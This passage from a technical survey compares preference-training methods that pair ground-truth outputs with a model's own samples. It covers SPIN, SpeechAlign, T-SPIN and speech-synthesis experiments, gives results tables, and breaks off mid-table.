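for the logistic loss. Both divergences are positive unless the distributions match, so for a small enough $\beta$ a better model than the checkpoint exists. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the data exactly, and it averages over the full distributions instead of a finite sample of pairs.

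Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also implies a ceiling, since a model that stops learning when it matches the ground truth cannot surpass it. On some tasks, people prefer a model's outputs to the references, as they did for the summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study.

A second theorem gives the result of a single round if training finds the exact minimum of the logistic loss. It is a special case of Theorem 4.3 from Pan and colleagues, with the last checkpoint as both the reference model and the source of the losers. One round at $\beta = 1$ would reach the data's distribution, and a smaller $\beta$ would overshoot it. In the earlier example with outputs A and B, an exact round at $\beta = 0.1$ took the model from producing A 40% of the time to 99.95%, far past the target of 60%. A second round would overshoot so far in the other direction that the model would almost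 never produce A. Each exact round multiplies the model's error, measured in log-odds, by $1 - 1/\beta$, so repeated rounds converge only if $\beta$ is above 0.5.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless used $\beta = 0.1$ for three rounds, and their model improved in each. Presumably training stopped far short of the minimum, because each round made only two passes through the data at a low learning rate. For the fourth round they raised $\beta$ to 5, reasoning that a model close to the target needs smaller changes. With $\beta = 5$, even a round that reached the minimum would remove only a fifth of the remaining error.

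### What SPIN achieved

Chen and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had already fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same dataset. From the second round on, they trained on the previous round's pairs as well as the new ones, 100,000 in all. They tested the result on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks, and on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers out of ten.

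| | Leaderboard average | Change | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | | 5.94 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | +2.66 | 6.46 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | +1.32 | 6.65 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | +0.85 | 6.78 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | +0.19 | not reported |

SPIN's comparisons are still informative, although its scores are dated. One more epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k lowered the average score to 57.23. With more epochs in the first round, the score levelled off below what the second round reached, so fresh losers and a new reference model brought a gain that longer training did not. Training the same starting model with DPO on about 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4 gave a score of 61.31, which SPIN passed in its second round without any ratings.

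More than three-quarters of the total gain came from two of the six benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Scores fell slightly on MMLU (broad knowledge) and Winogrande (commonsense reasoning).

OpenAI's models, not people, wrote the UltraChat dialogues used as "ground truth" in this experiment, so SPIN was partly distilling a stronger model into a weaker one. The starting model had also learned to imitate these dialogues before the first round. Both facts probably made the winners and losers more alike than human and machine text would be, and so favoured the method.

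The sample outputs suggest that the model learned some of both the substance and the style of the winning answers. One prompt gives two addresses in Bonn and asks whether they are the same place. The starting model and the model after one round wrongly said yes, but after two rounds the model said no and explained why. Another prompt asks how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compares with that of nearby towns. The ground-truth answer is a disclaimer about having no access to current data, followed by suggestions of where to look. After three rounds, the model opened with almost the same disclaimer but had not learned to withhold figures, and it went on to give growth rates to one decimal place, citing a report by the consultancy PwC.

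### Real speech against synthetic speech

SpeechAlign, from Zhang et al., applies the same loop to a speech synthesiser in which the distribution gap was itself a problem. The synthesiser's first model turns text into the first of eight layers of codec tokens, and its second model fills in the other seven. The second model trains on first-layer tokens from real recordings, but in use it receives tokens generated by the first model. Zhang et al. plotted the first model's internal representations of the two kinds of token and found two separate clusters.

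To see whether the mismatch mattered, they gave the second model both kinds of input. Word error rate, the proportion of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the output, was 5.9% with tokens from real recordings and 7.2% with synthetic tokens. Similarity to the target voice was higher with the real tokens, at 0.93 against 0.87. In this system, learning to produce tokens that resemble the ground truth is useful even where a listener would hear no difference, because the second model works best on tokens that look real.

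Zhang et al. built 50,000 pairs from LibriSpeech, a corpus of recorded audiobooks, with the real tokens as winner and the first model's tokens as loser. They also tested whether people prefer the real tokens, as users of this pairing often assume. The second model turned both sides of 100 pairs into audio, and listeners preferred the version from real tokens in 71% of pairs, heard no difference in 21% and preferred the synthetic version in 8%. So about three in ten labels did not match listeners' preferences, at least when both sides passed through the same second model.

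The table gives word error rates, with voice similarity in brackets. VCTK is a separate corpus whose speakers do not appear in the preference data.

| | LibriSpeech | VCTK |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.2 (0.87) | 8.8 (0.79) |
| More SFT on the real tokens | 8.0 (0.88) | 9.8 (0.80) |
| DPO, round 1 | 6.7 (0.88) | 8.5 (0.82) |
| DPO, round 2 | 6.2 (0.89) | 8.0 (0.83) |
| DPO, round 3 | 6.0 (0.90) | 7.9 (0.83) |

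As with SPIN, DPO lowered the error rates, whereas further training to imitate the same winners raised them, and the last round brought the smallest reduction. Three rounds brought the LibriSpeech error rate close to the 5.9% that the second stage reached with real tokens, although that figure comes from a different test. The two clusters of representations also merged into one. Real recordings still had much lower error rates, 4.0% on LibriSpeech and 1.7% on VCTK, so most of the remaining errors may come from parts of the system that this training did not change.

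Training on 50,000 pairs improved every metric over using none, but 250,000 pairs did no better. The method also worked on a much smaller first-stage model of 130 million parameters, reducing its error rate from 11.4% to 9.3% in one round.

### Images with one picture per prompt

Many image datasets have only one picture for each prompt, which rules out ordinary preference training. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapt SPIN to this case. The main obstacle is that the loss needs the probability of an output, and a diffusion model can reach the same picture through too many denoising paths to add up their probabilities. They therefore compare whole paths instead of finished pictures. For a real picture they construct a path by adding noise step by step, and for a generated one they use the path that the model took.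 The probability of a path splits into one factor per step, each of which the model can calculate. They also derive an approximation that takes less computation and does not need the intermediate pictures.

They started from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and took their winners from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images, discarding the images people had rejected. After one round, the model beat one trained by SFT on the same winners. After two, it beat a model trained by an adapted form of DPO on both the chosen and the rejected images. After three, its images outscored the starting model's in 79.8% of comparisons on PickScore, a model of human preferences, and in 88.4% on a measure of aesthetic quality.

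PickScore was trained on the same dataset that supplied the winners, so it tends to give higher scores to images that resemble them. The winners are also unusual for ground truth because they are generated images that had already won a comparison with another generated image. The distribution gap between them and the model's own samples is therefore likely to be smaller than the gap between photographs and generated images, and more of it reflects what people like.

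### How much the losers contribute

SPIN, its image version and SpeechAlign all beat SFT trained on the same winners. This is surprising because Pan and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.5) that training on such pairs is nearly equivalent to SFT if $\beta$ is small and the current model generates a new loser at every step.

The derivation replaces each pair's weight with an approximation for small margins:

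$$\sigma(-m) \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{m}{4}$$

The constant part gives every pair a weight of one half, as at the start of a run, so the losers' contributions average out:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

To see the cancellation, consider a model with a single parameter $p$ that produces output A with probability $p = 0.8$ and output B otherwise. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1/0.8 = 1.25$, and the derivative of $\log(1-p)$ is $-1/0.2 = -5$. A is the loser 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the average derivative over losers is $0.8 \times 1.25 - 0.2 \times 5 = 0$. This leaves only the winners' contribution, which is the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$.

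The $-m/4$ part adds a correction. Most of its terms vanish for the same reason or slightly change the weight on the winners. The exception is the loser's gradient multiplied by the loser's own implicit reward, whose average is $\beta$ times the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model. For small $\beta$ the sum is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \left( -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right)$$

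This is SFT on the winners plus a mild penalty for leaving the reference model.

The approximation is close only at small margins. At a margin of 1, the true weight is 0.27 and the approximate one is 0.25. At a margin of 2, they are 0.12 and 0, and at larger margins the approximate weight is negative, which makes no sense. The theorem therefore describes early updates and whole runs whose margins stay around 1 or below, but not a run in which easy pairs have pushed the margins to 5.

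Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through SFT but no preference training. As winners, they used the response that a reward model rated best of the five available for each prompt. These winners are not strictly ground truth, but the theorem only requires their source to stay fixed. They compared online DPO with further SFT on the same winners. They evaluated both on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a baseline's, with a correction for length.

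| Source of prompts | Before training | SFT on the winners | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant 2 (4,603 prompts) | 12.7 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts) | 12.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 |

On four other benchmarks, the two methods were within a point of each other, so the losers added very little. They may still have helped slightly, since online DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, each an average of three runs.

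The theorem assumes that losers are sampled from the current model, but SPIN generates them once per round from the old checkpoint, which might explain its advantage. The cancellation is exact at the first update of a round. Once the model has moved, the average over old samples is no longer zero, and lowering their probability pushes the model further from the old checkpoint, which SFT does not do.

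The starting model's earlier training may matter more. Pan and colleagues chose prompts that their model had not seen during SFT, so it could learn a lot just by imitating the winners. The models in SPIN and SpeechAlign had already trained on the data that supplied their winners. This could explain why more SFT didn't help them, but not why DPO did.

A later replication also makes SPIN's advantage look less secure. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared SPIN with SFT using the same starting model as Chen and colleagues, again with UltraChat data, but on ten mostly harder benchmarks. The starting model averaged 38.56. SFT raised the average to 40.65 with 50,000 examples and to 42.01 with all 200,000. SPIN with 50,000 examples peaked at 41.14 in its third round, about half a point above SFT on the same number of examples but below SFT on the full dataset. Here,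 further SFT improved the model substantially instead of harming it. Whether SPIN beats SFT seems to depend on the benchmarks and on how well the SFT is tuned.

### When the samples catch up with the ground truth

If SPIN works, it gradually removes the difference it learns from. Chen and colleagues report shrinking gains, which are consistent with this, and take them as a sign that the model was approaching its limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value from the third round onwards and raised $\beta$ fiftyfold in the fourth, and either change alone could have made the later gains smaller.

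Wang and colleagues argue that a vanishing difference between winner and loser makes training unstable as well as slow. If the two responses are identical, the margin is zero whatever the model, so the loss on that pair is constant and its gradient is zero. An exact match is improbable for a long response. More realistically, the two distributions match while individual responses still differ. By Chen and colleagues' theorem, the loss would then leave the model unchanged given unlimited data. With only 50,000 pairs, however, each label is in effect a random choice between two equally good responses. Every pair still starts with a weight of one half, so the model makes full-sized updates in arbitrary directions and can start to memorise the random labels. Easy pairs have the opposite problem, because their updates have a consistent direction but their weight disappears.

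In the replication, SPIN's average fell in three of the four rounds after the first, but never by more than 0.3 points, which could be noise. The replication also used only the newest losers in each round, whereas Chen and colleagues also kept those from the previous round. Mixing in older losers may have made the original results more stable.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, T-SPIN, adds a third response to each pair: a sample $y_0$ that the starting model generated before the first round. With their default settings, the loss from the second round onwards is

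$$\ell\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big) + 0.1\,\ell\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_l) - \log \pi_\theta(y_0)\big)$$

where $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ and $y_l$ is a sample from the latest checkpoint. The second term trains the model to prefer its recent samples to its original ones. That difference grows as the model improves, so some signal remains after the first term has faded. The term assumes that later samples are better, and a round that damaged the model would make those labels wrong.

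T-SPIN also drops the reference model. In the second round of SPIN, Wang and colleagues found that for nearly half of the samples, the ground truth had a higher implicit reward than the model's own response but a lower log-probability. SPIN's loss treated these pairs as correctly ranked, even though the model was still more likely to generate its own response. Comparing log-probabilities directly removes this mismatch, but it also removes the reference model's limit on how far the model can drift.

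The table shows averages over the ten benchmarks. The middle column is T-SPIN without the second term, which isolates the effect of removing the reference model.

| Round | SPIN | T-SPIN without original samples | T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 39.84 | 39.45 | 42.56 |
| 3 | 41.14 | 41.63 | 42.79 |
| 4 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 43.23 |
| 5 | 40.62 | 41.79 | 43.47 |

By the fifth round, removing the reference model accounts for 1.2 points of the improvement over SPIN, and the original samples account for another 1.7. T-SPIN improves in every round and finishes above SFT trained on four times as many examples. However, its one large jump, in the second round, comes mostly from a rise from 7 to 27 on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions about things like format and length. The jump also comes too early to be explained by the original samples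 making up for a training signal that had run out. The original samples may simply be useful as losers because they have clear faults that the newer ones no longer have.

*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reuses old material. Its method, TPAW, draws losers from the last three checkpoints and measures each pair's margin against all three as reference models. It gives most weight to the reference that yields the smallest margin, so a pair with a large margin against one checkpoint can still affect training through another. When a winner has become less probable than it was under the reference model, a second rule multiplies its negative implicit reward by a factor greater than one, which increases the loss and strengthens the push to raise the winner's probability.

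Li and colleagues report that TPAW outperformed their baselines across several models. Their results for SPIN also help test the claim of instability. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, SPIN raised the average on the older leaderboard from 56.28 to 57.13 in the first round and then to 57.26, 57.47 and 57.61. The gains were small after the first round, but the score never fell. On a newer and harder set of benchmarks, SPIN improved for three rounds and slipped by 0.2 points in the fourth. TPAW scored 57.27 on the older leaderboard after one round, only 0.14 above SPIN. TPAW had no earlier checkpoints to draw on at that stage, so only its extra emphasis on winners could have made the difference.

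## When a ground-truth winner makes the comparison too easy

SPIN and SpeechAlign improved their models by pairing ground truth with the models' own samples. When other groups tried the same pairing, some of their models learned less than they did from ranked samples, and others lost the ability to produce usable speech.

### A training win rate of 99.9%

Tian and colleagues compared two ways of building pairs for a text-to-speech model with 1.15 billion parameters. The preference data came from LibriSpeech, 960 hours of audiobooks that were already part of the model's 55,000 hours of original training data, so neither method added new recordings. For each text, the model generated ten utterances. One method used the human recording as the winner and a randomly chosen utterance as the loser. The other ranked the ten utterances by speaker similarity, which measures how closely the voice matches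 the clip in the prompt, then took the winner from the top 20% and the loser from the bottom 20%.

Both runs used DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1, a low learning rate and large batches, so one pass through the data took only 350 updates. Every 50 updates, Tian and colleagues measured word error rate, speaker similarity and a predicted listener rating. The ranked run beat both the starting model and the ground-truth run on all three, although the ranking had used only one of them. Ground-truth winners also gave worse results than ranked ones when $\beta$ was 1 or 0.01.

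The ground-truth run reached its 99.9% training win rate after 20 updates, about 6% of a pass through the data. Since each pair appears once per pass, the model was presumably ranking pairs correctly before training on them. Tian and colleagues conclude that natural and generated speech are trivial to tell apart once both are codec tokens, and that the model therefore did little to explore the features that would have improved its speech.

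The win rate is consistent with this explanation but isn't proof of it, because any margin above zero counts as a success. If every margin were 0.05, the win rate would be 100%, but each pair would still have 97.5% of its starting weight. Tian and colleagues don't report the margins, so it is unclear how much of the training signal was left after 20 updates.

The results for different values of $\beta$ don't settle this either, because the pairs could have lost their weight at all three settings. At $\beta = 0.01$, a pair reaches a margin of 5 only when the winner's log-probability has risen by 500 relative to the loser's. A ten-second utterance in this system has 4,000 tokens, so this requires an average shift of only 0.125 per token.

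The two runs also used different losers, random samples in one and the worst samples in the other, so some of the ranked pairs' advantage may have come from the losers.

The human recording was also not always the best available winner. The table gives Tian and colleagues' test results for the starting model. They picked the best and worst of ten samples separately for each metric, so the three best scores may come from different samples.

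| | Word error rate (%) | Speaker similarity | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 1.8 | 0.625 | 4.08 |
| Average sample | 4.5 | 0.635 | 3.80 |
| Best of ten samples | 1.4 | 0.722 | 4.14 |
| Worst of ten samples | 13.5 | 0.520 | 3.30 |

The best sample beat the human recording on every metric. Even the average sample scored slightly higher on speaker similarity, perhaps because the model copies the sound of the prompt clip while the speaker's other recordings vary. If the training data had similar scores, the average gap in speaker similarity between winner and loser was about −0.01 for the ground-truth pairs and nearly 0.2 for the ranked pairs. That would explain why the model learned less about matching voices from the ground-truth pairs. Their poor result on word error rate is harder to explain, since the recordings had less than half as many errors as the average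 sample.

### When the model collapses

Speech restoration seems better suited to ground-truth winners. The prompt is a recording damaged by noise, echo, distortion or missing frequencies, and the ground truth is the clean original the model is meant to recover. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested ground-truth winners in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, using AnyEnhance, a model that generates clean speech by filling in masked tokens.

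Each of their standard pairs consisted of two outputs from the same model. They kept a pair only if the winner scored higher on measures of listening quality, signal fidelity, word preservation and voice preservation. Training on about 3,000 such pairs raised the predicted listening quality from 4.35 to 4.65 out of five. In a separate run, they always used the clean original as the winner, and the model collapsed. Its training win rate saturated and its margins became enormous (the plot's scale runs to 100,000).

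Margins that large are puzzling because a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its margin grows, which should have stopped the growth much earlier. In 32-bit arithmetic, the weight rounds to zero once the margin passes about 104. A few harder pairs probably kept some weight, and updates on them also raised the margins of the easy pairs. An adaptive optimiser such as Adam could have added to this, since it enlarges steps when gradients have been small for a while. A model can therefore keep moving towards an easy difference long after most pairs have stopped contributing to the gradient.

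Zhang and colleagues also ran SFT on the clean originals and, separately, on the winners from the ranked pairs. Both runs improved the model slightly and then stopped helping. Since training on the clean originals alone did not make the model collapse, the damage probably came from contrasting them with the losers.

Their explanation is that DPO rewards a larger ratio between the winner's and the loser's probabilities, and that with a fixed target the model can increase this ratio by drastically suppressing everything except the ground truth. This cannot be quite right, because probabilities sum to one, so a model that suppressed every other output would reproduce the ground truth perfectly, at least on its training recordings. More likely, the model suppresses outputs similar to the losers, and the probability shifts to outputs that are neither winners nor losers, including bad ones.

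Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, observed part of this in CosyVoice, a speech model with 300 million parameters. They trained it with DPO for two passes, with real recordings as winners and the starting model's samples as losers, then measured changes in log-probability on a fixed set of 1,000 utterances. The average log-probability fell by 1.448 per token for the samples and by 0.348 per token for the recordings, and no recording became more probable. Over 100 tokens, a fall of 0.348 per token makes a recording about $10^{15}$ times less probable. The loss still decreases, because the samples' log-probabilities fell further. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin over 100 tokens would be 11, which leaves a weight of about 0.00002.

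The model's word error rate rose from 3.87% to 4.59% on LibriTTS, the corpus that supplied the recordings, and from 4.27% to 6.33% on a second test set. When Vu and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to 0.01, the error rates reached 29.78% and 63.02%. Pairs keep their weight for longer when $\beta$ is smaller, so the model moved much further from its starting point. The early loss of weight at the higher $\beta$ seems to have limited the damage here. For Tian and colleagues' ranked pairs, however, 0.01 was the best of the three settings, presumably because those pairs moved the model in a more useful direction.

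### Changing only the winner

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis*, removed one weakness of Tian and colleagues' comparison by using the same losers with different winners. They trained CosyVoice2, a half-billion-parameter model, to produce Mandarin speech with laughs, coughs, sighs and similar sounds. The model first had four passes of SFT on a corpus of such speech, then generated eight utterances for each text in a 100-hour portion of that corpus. They counted the errors in each utterance using a speech recogniser that transcribes both words and non-verbal sounds.

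The table shows error rates after one pass of preference training. The starting model's rate was 3.47%. In the last column, the loss includes an SFT term on the winners.

| Winner | Loser | DPO (%) | DPO plus SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Worst sample | 93.42 | 9.43 |
| Ground truth or best sample, whichever had fewer errors | Worst sample | 65.18 | 7.64 |
| Best sample | Sample without non-verbal sounds | 22.95 | 3.68 |
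| Best sample | Worst sample | 2.59 | 3.03 |

With ground-truth winners, the recogniser could identify almost none of what the text specified. Changing only the winners, to the model's own best samples, instead produced an improvement of about a quarter over the starting model.

Wrong labels are unlikely to have caused the failure. In the second row, Li and colleagues used the ground truth as the winner only if the recogniser found fewer errors in it than in the best sample. The error rate still reached 65%, even though every ground-truth winner was better by their own metric.

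In the third row, the model generated both utterances, but the loser lacked the non-verbal sounds altogether. Training on these pairs also made the model much worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to the starting model rarely leaving these sounds out, so such losers were weak examples of its mistakes. A missing laugh is also an easy difference to learn. Easy comparisons can apparently do harm even when neither utterance is ground truth, though much less than in the first row.

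Adding an SFT term prevented most of the damage by directly raising the probability of the winners. The model trained on ground truth still ended up making nearly three times as many errors as it did at the start.

### Recognising the source in safety training

Language models also leave traces in the text they generate, because they differ in style, length and formatting. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues tested whether these differences interfere with safety training. They used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model had first undergone SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples.

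They then built several sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 safety prompts. In some sets, they labelled responses by source. The winner came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the dataset's human-preferred answers, and the loser came from the model being trained. In other sets, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool generated by several models. In the remaining set, the reward model picked them from samples generated by the model being trained.

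Wang and colleagues gave the trained models 100 jailbreaking prompts and had GPT-4o rate how harmful the answers were. Models trained on their own ranked samples were the most resistant, followed by those trained on mixed pools, and those trained on pairs labelled by source were the least resistant. The reward model had labelled the mixed pools too, so reward-model labelling can't fully explain why the self-generated pairs did better.

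A low training loss did not indicate a safer model in this comparison. With GPT-4o winners, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there, while with the model's own ranked samples it fell slowly and remained fairly high.

Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each set to measure how obvious the difference between winners and losers was. The classifier computes a weighted sum of numbers that describe a response, using learned weights, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. It was trained to give winners a 1 and losers a 0. If a weighted sum is enough to separate the two groups, the classifier's loss is low and the groups are called linearly separable. Nearly all the winners in the GPT-4o pairs scored close to 1 and nearly all the losers close to 0, whereas the scores overlapped in the self-generated pairs.

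Wang and colleagues then plotted the classifier's loss against vulnerability to jailbreaks for every combination of model and dataset. Models trained on moderately separable pairs were the safest. They suggest that highly separable pairs let a model reduce its loss by learning superficial patterns, while nearly inseparable pairs may differ little in safety or even have contradictory labels. The DPO gradient could produce the same pattern, since the weight on obvious pairs becomes very small and updates from contradictory labels largely cancel out.

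The plot does not establish that separability caused the differences in safety, because the datasets also differed in the source and quality of their responses. The reward model selected responses for safety, whereas a GPT-4o answer might differ from the trained model's answer mainly in style, especially when both were safe. A cleaner test would vary separability while keeping the difference in safety constant.

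Wang and colleagues also tried to identify the superficial cues. On pairs with human-preferred winners, they matched the average lengths of winners and losers, removed formatting artefacts such as stray speaker labels, or kept only pairs whose two responses were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these changes made the models clearly safer, and with only 100 test prompts, all the effects could have been noise. But each experiment removed only one cue, so if length, formatting and wording all reveal the source, a model can still use the other two.

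On general tasks, the choice of pairs seemed to matter much less. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 general prompts and averaged the scores on five benchmarks. Across all the ways of building pairs, the averages ranged from 56% to 58% for Llama 3.1 and were all 63% for Qwen 2.5.

### Why SPIN and SpeechAlign improved

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. SPIN and SpeechAlign did better than their starting models and further SFT on the same winners, but neither was compared with ranked samples. Tian and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that ground-truth or outside winners did worse than ranked samples. Both findings can hold for the same model. The results of Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Vu and colleagues conflict more directly with the successes, because preference training made their models worse.

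Earlier training on the same data doesn't explain the difference. The models in SPIN and SpeechAlign had it, but so did those of Tian and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, which still had the problem.

Fresh losers cannot explain the first gains either, because SPIN and SpeechAlign both improved in the first round, when all the losers came from the starting model. Fresh samples can also do harm.

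Vu and colleagues trained CosyVoice in two stages. In the first, each winner began with part of an utterance from an outside source and ended with the model's own continuation. In the second, the whole outside utterance was the winner, and the partly trained model generated new losers. With real recordings as the outside source, the final word error rate was 4.26%, better than the 4.59% from ordinary DPO but worse than the original 3.87%. With utterances from a stronger speech model, the second stage raised the error rate by about one percentage point and undid the gains of the first. Vu and colleagues suggest that rejecting samples from an already improved model may have discouraged what it had just learned. However, the second stage also changed the winners and reset the optimiser, so the new losers may not be the cause.

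The amount of training matters, even for ranked pairs. The error rate of Li and colleagues' best setup rose from 2.59% after one pass to 31.32% after two. Zhang and colleagues trained for up to 20,000 steps on about 3,000 pairs, which is more than six passes even if each step used a single pair. Tian and colleagues made one pass of 350 updates. This difference in training may explain why their ground-truth run only trailed the ranked one, while Zhang and colleagues' model collapsed.

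But the number of passes doesn't explain which runs succeeded. SPIN succeeded with two passes per round, while Li and colleagues' ground-truth run failed after one. The learning rate, $\beta$ and the length of the outputs also affect how far a model moves, so the number of passes is only a crude measure of that movement. Training for longer can turn a slightly harmful direction into a collapse, but it doesn't explain why the direction was harmful.

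### What the distribution gap contains

The size of the distribution gap is not a sufficient explanation, although SPIN's gap was probably modest. In SpeechAlign, Zhang et al. reduced their model's errors even though the model represented real and synthetic tokens as two separate clusters.

Vu and colleagues' results suggest that how the winner and loser differ matters more than how much they differ. They trained CosyVoice and a second model, GPT-SoVITS, on pairs whose winners were either real recordings or utterances from Qwen3-TTS, a stronger speech model. The losers were always samples from the starting model. The table shows word error rates after ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$.

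| | CosyVoice, LibriTTS | CosyVoice, second test | GPT-SoVITS, LibriTTS | GPT-SoVITS, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.87% | 4.27% | 9.50% | 4.27% |
| Real recordings as winners | 4.59% | 6.33% | 18.12% | 5.25% |
| Qwen3-TTS as winner | 3.27% | 2.60% | 7.54% | 4.46% |

Real recordings made both models worse on both tests, while Qwen3-TTS utterances improved them in three of the four cases and made them slightly worse in the fourth.

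For CosyVoice, the log-probabilities changed by almost the same amount with either source of winners. With real recordings, the log-probability per token fell by 0.348 for the winners and 1.448 for the model's own samples. With Qwen3-TTS, it fell by 0.318 and 1.400. On a 100-token example, both runs would have a margin of about 11 and almost no weight left. A saturated margin can therefore accompany either better or worse speech. The model must have learned something more useful before saturation in one run than in the other.

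A likely reason is that the recordings lost most of their lead over the starting model in word error rate when they were converted to tokens. CosyVoice can learn only from speech in its own token format, so Vu and colleagues converted both kinds of winner into that format and back into audio. Qwen3-TTS kept its lead, with an error rate that rose only from 2.7% to 2.9% after conversion, compared with 4.2% for the starting model. (These figures pool all the words in the test, whereas the table averages over utterances.) In the pairs with real recordings, the model could therefore still tell which sample was the recording, but there was little difference in intelligibility left for it to learn from.

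This would also explain SpeechAlign's success, because the ground truth was still better after tokenisation, with real tokens giving fewer word errors than synthetic ones.

The explanation does not easily account for the second row of Li and colleagues' results, where the ground truth served as winner only if it had fewer errors than the best sample. If the recogniser scored the original recordings, tokenisation could have removed some of that advantage. But if it scored the tokenised versions, the collapse happened even though the winners did have fewer errors. The size of the advantage may matter too, since a winner with one fewer error could still differ from the loser in hundreds of irrelevant ways.

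There is no such conversion for text, but whether it helps a model to learn the source of a response still depends on the test. Wang and colleagues' averages for general tasks combine two opposite effects. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, all six models scored 4 to 11 percentage points higher with GPT-4o winners than with their own ranked samples. With the dataset's preferred answers as winners, the closest match to SPIN, the advantage was 3 to 8 points. On MMLU, which tests broad knowledge, both kinds of outside winner gave scores equal to or lower than those from ranked samples.

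SPIN shows a similar pattern, with a large gain on TruthfulQA and a slight fall on MMLU. Training on outside answers may well make a model more careful about common misconceptions, or give it a cautious style that scores well on TruthfulQA, without making it better at resisting jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues did not test mathematics, where SPIN made its other large gain.

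## Sampling several outputs and ranking them with a metric

If the winner and the loser both come from the model being trained, their source doesn't show which is better, so the label has to come from something else, usually a score. A developer generates several outputs for one prompt, scores them, and pairs a high-scoring output with a low-scoring one. Sampling and sorting are easy, so the value of the pairs depends mostly on how good the score is.

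### From prompts to pairs

Developers often reuse prompts from earlier training. For the Japanese language models in *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) took most of the preference prompts at random from the SFT data and added one set of safety prompts. Prompts don't need ground-truth outputs, so developers can also write new ones that target a weakness. *AlignDPO* adds 3,000 difficult texts, such as tongue twisters and phone numbers, to 500,000 ordinary sentences, and pairs each difficult text with ten voice clips instead of one.

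Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MimicLM*, used ranked samples to address a mismatch between their training data and real use. Their model takes a sentence spoken by one person and repeats it in another person's voice and style. Recordings of two people saying the same sentence are scarce, so SFT used synthetic speech as the source and a real recording as the target. On their own test set, the word error rate was 4.3% with synthetic sources but 15.8% with real recordings, which are what users would supply. The real sources had no ground-truth outputs, but a speech recogniser could still check whether an output kept the words. Preference training on ranked samples lowered the error rate on real sources to 13.8%.

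The next step is to draw several samples per prompt. The temperature controls how varied they are. The model divides its raw scores for the next token by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If one token is nine times as probable as another at temperature 1, it is 81 times as probable at 0.5 and three times as probable at 2. Developers usually also cut off the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p. Li and colleagues, who trained a speech model to produce laughs and coughs, used looser cut-offs when generating candidates than when testing the model, because they wanted more variety.

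Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback*, reduced the computation needed to get many candidates from a model that cleans up noisy recordings. They ran the model once over the tokens of the clean original to get a probability distribution for every position, then drew 32 sequences from those distributions. The model therefore predicts each token from the original's earlier tokens instead of the candidate's, so the candidates don't show how mistakes build up when the model generates speech on its own.

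After scoring, the simplest rule pairs the best sample with the worst. Liu and colleagues use a judge model to score four answers per prompt from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and they form a pair only if the best score is above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. Scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2 give no pair because even the best answer is poor, and scores of 9, 9, 8 and 8 give none because the answers are too close. If several answers share the top score, they pick one at random as the winner. If several share the bottom score, they use up to two as losers.

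Many scorers give higher scores to long answers, so length needs a separate check. Liu and colleagues discard a pair if one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This removes extreme cases, but every winner could still be 40% longer than its loser. Tian and colleagues tried to control length in the loss instead. Their DPO model produced longer speech than the human recordings, and dividing each log-probability by the output's length reduced this lengthening. It also made the results less sensitive to $\beta$, but none of the length-normalised runs did as well as the best run without normalisation.

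### Eight samples for one prompt

In this made-up example, a text-to-speech model receives a 15-word sentence and a clip of the voice to imitate, and generates eight utterances.

| Sample | Wrong words | Word error rate | Voice similarity | Length (seconds) |
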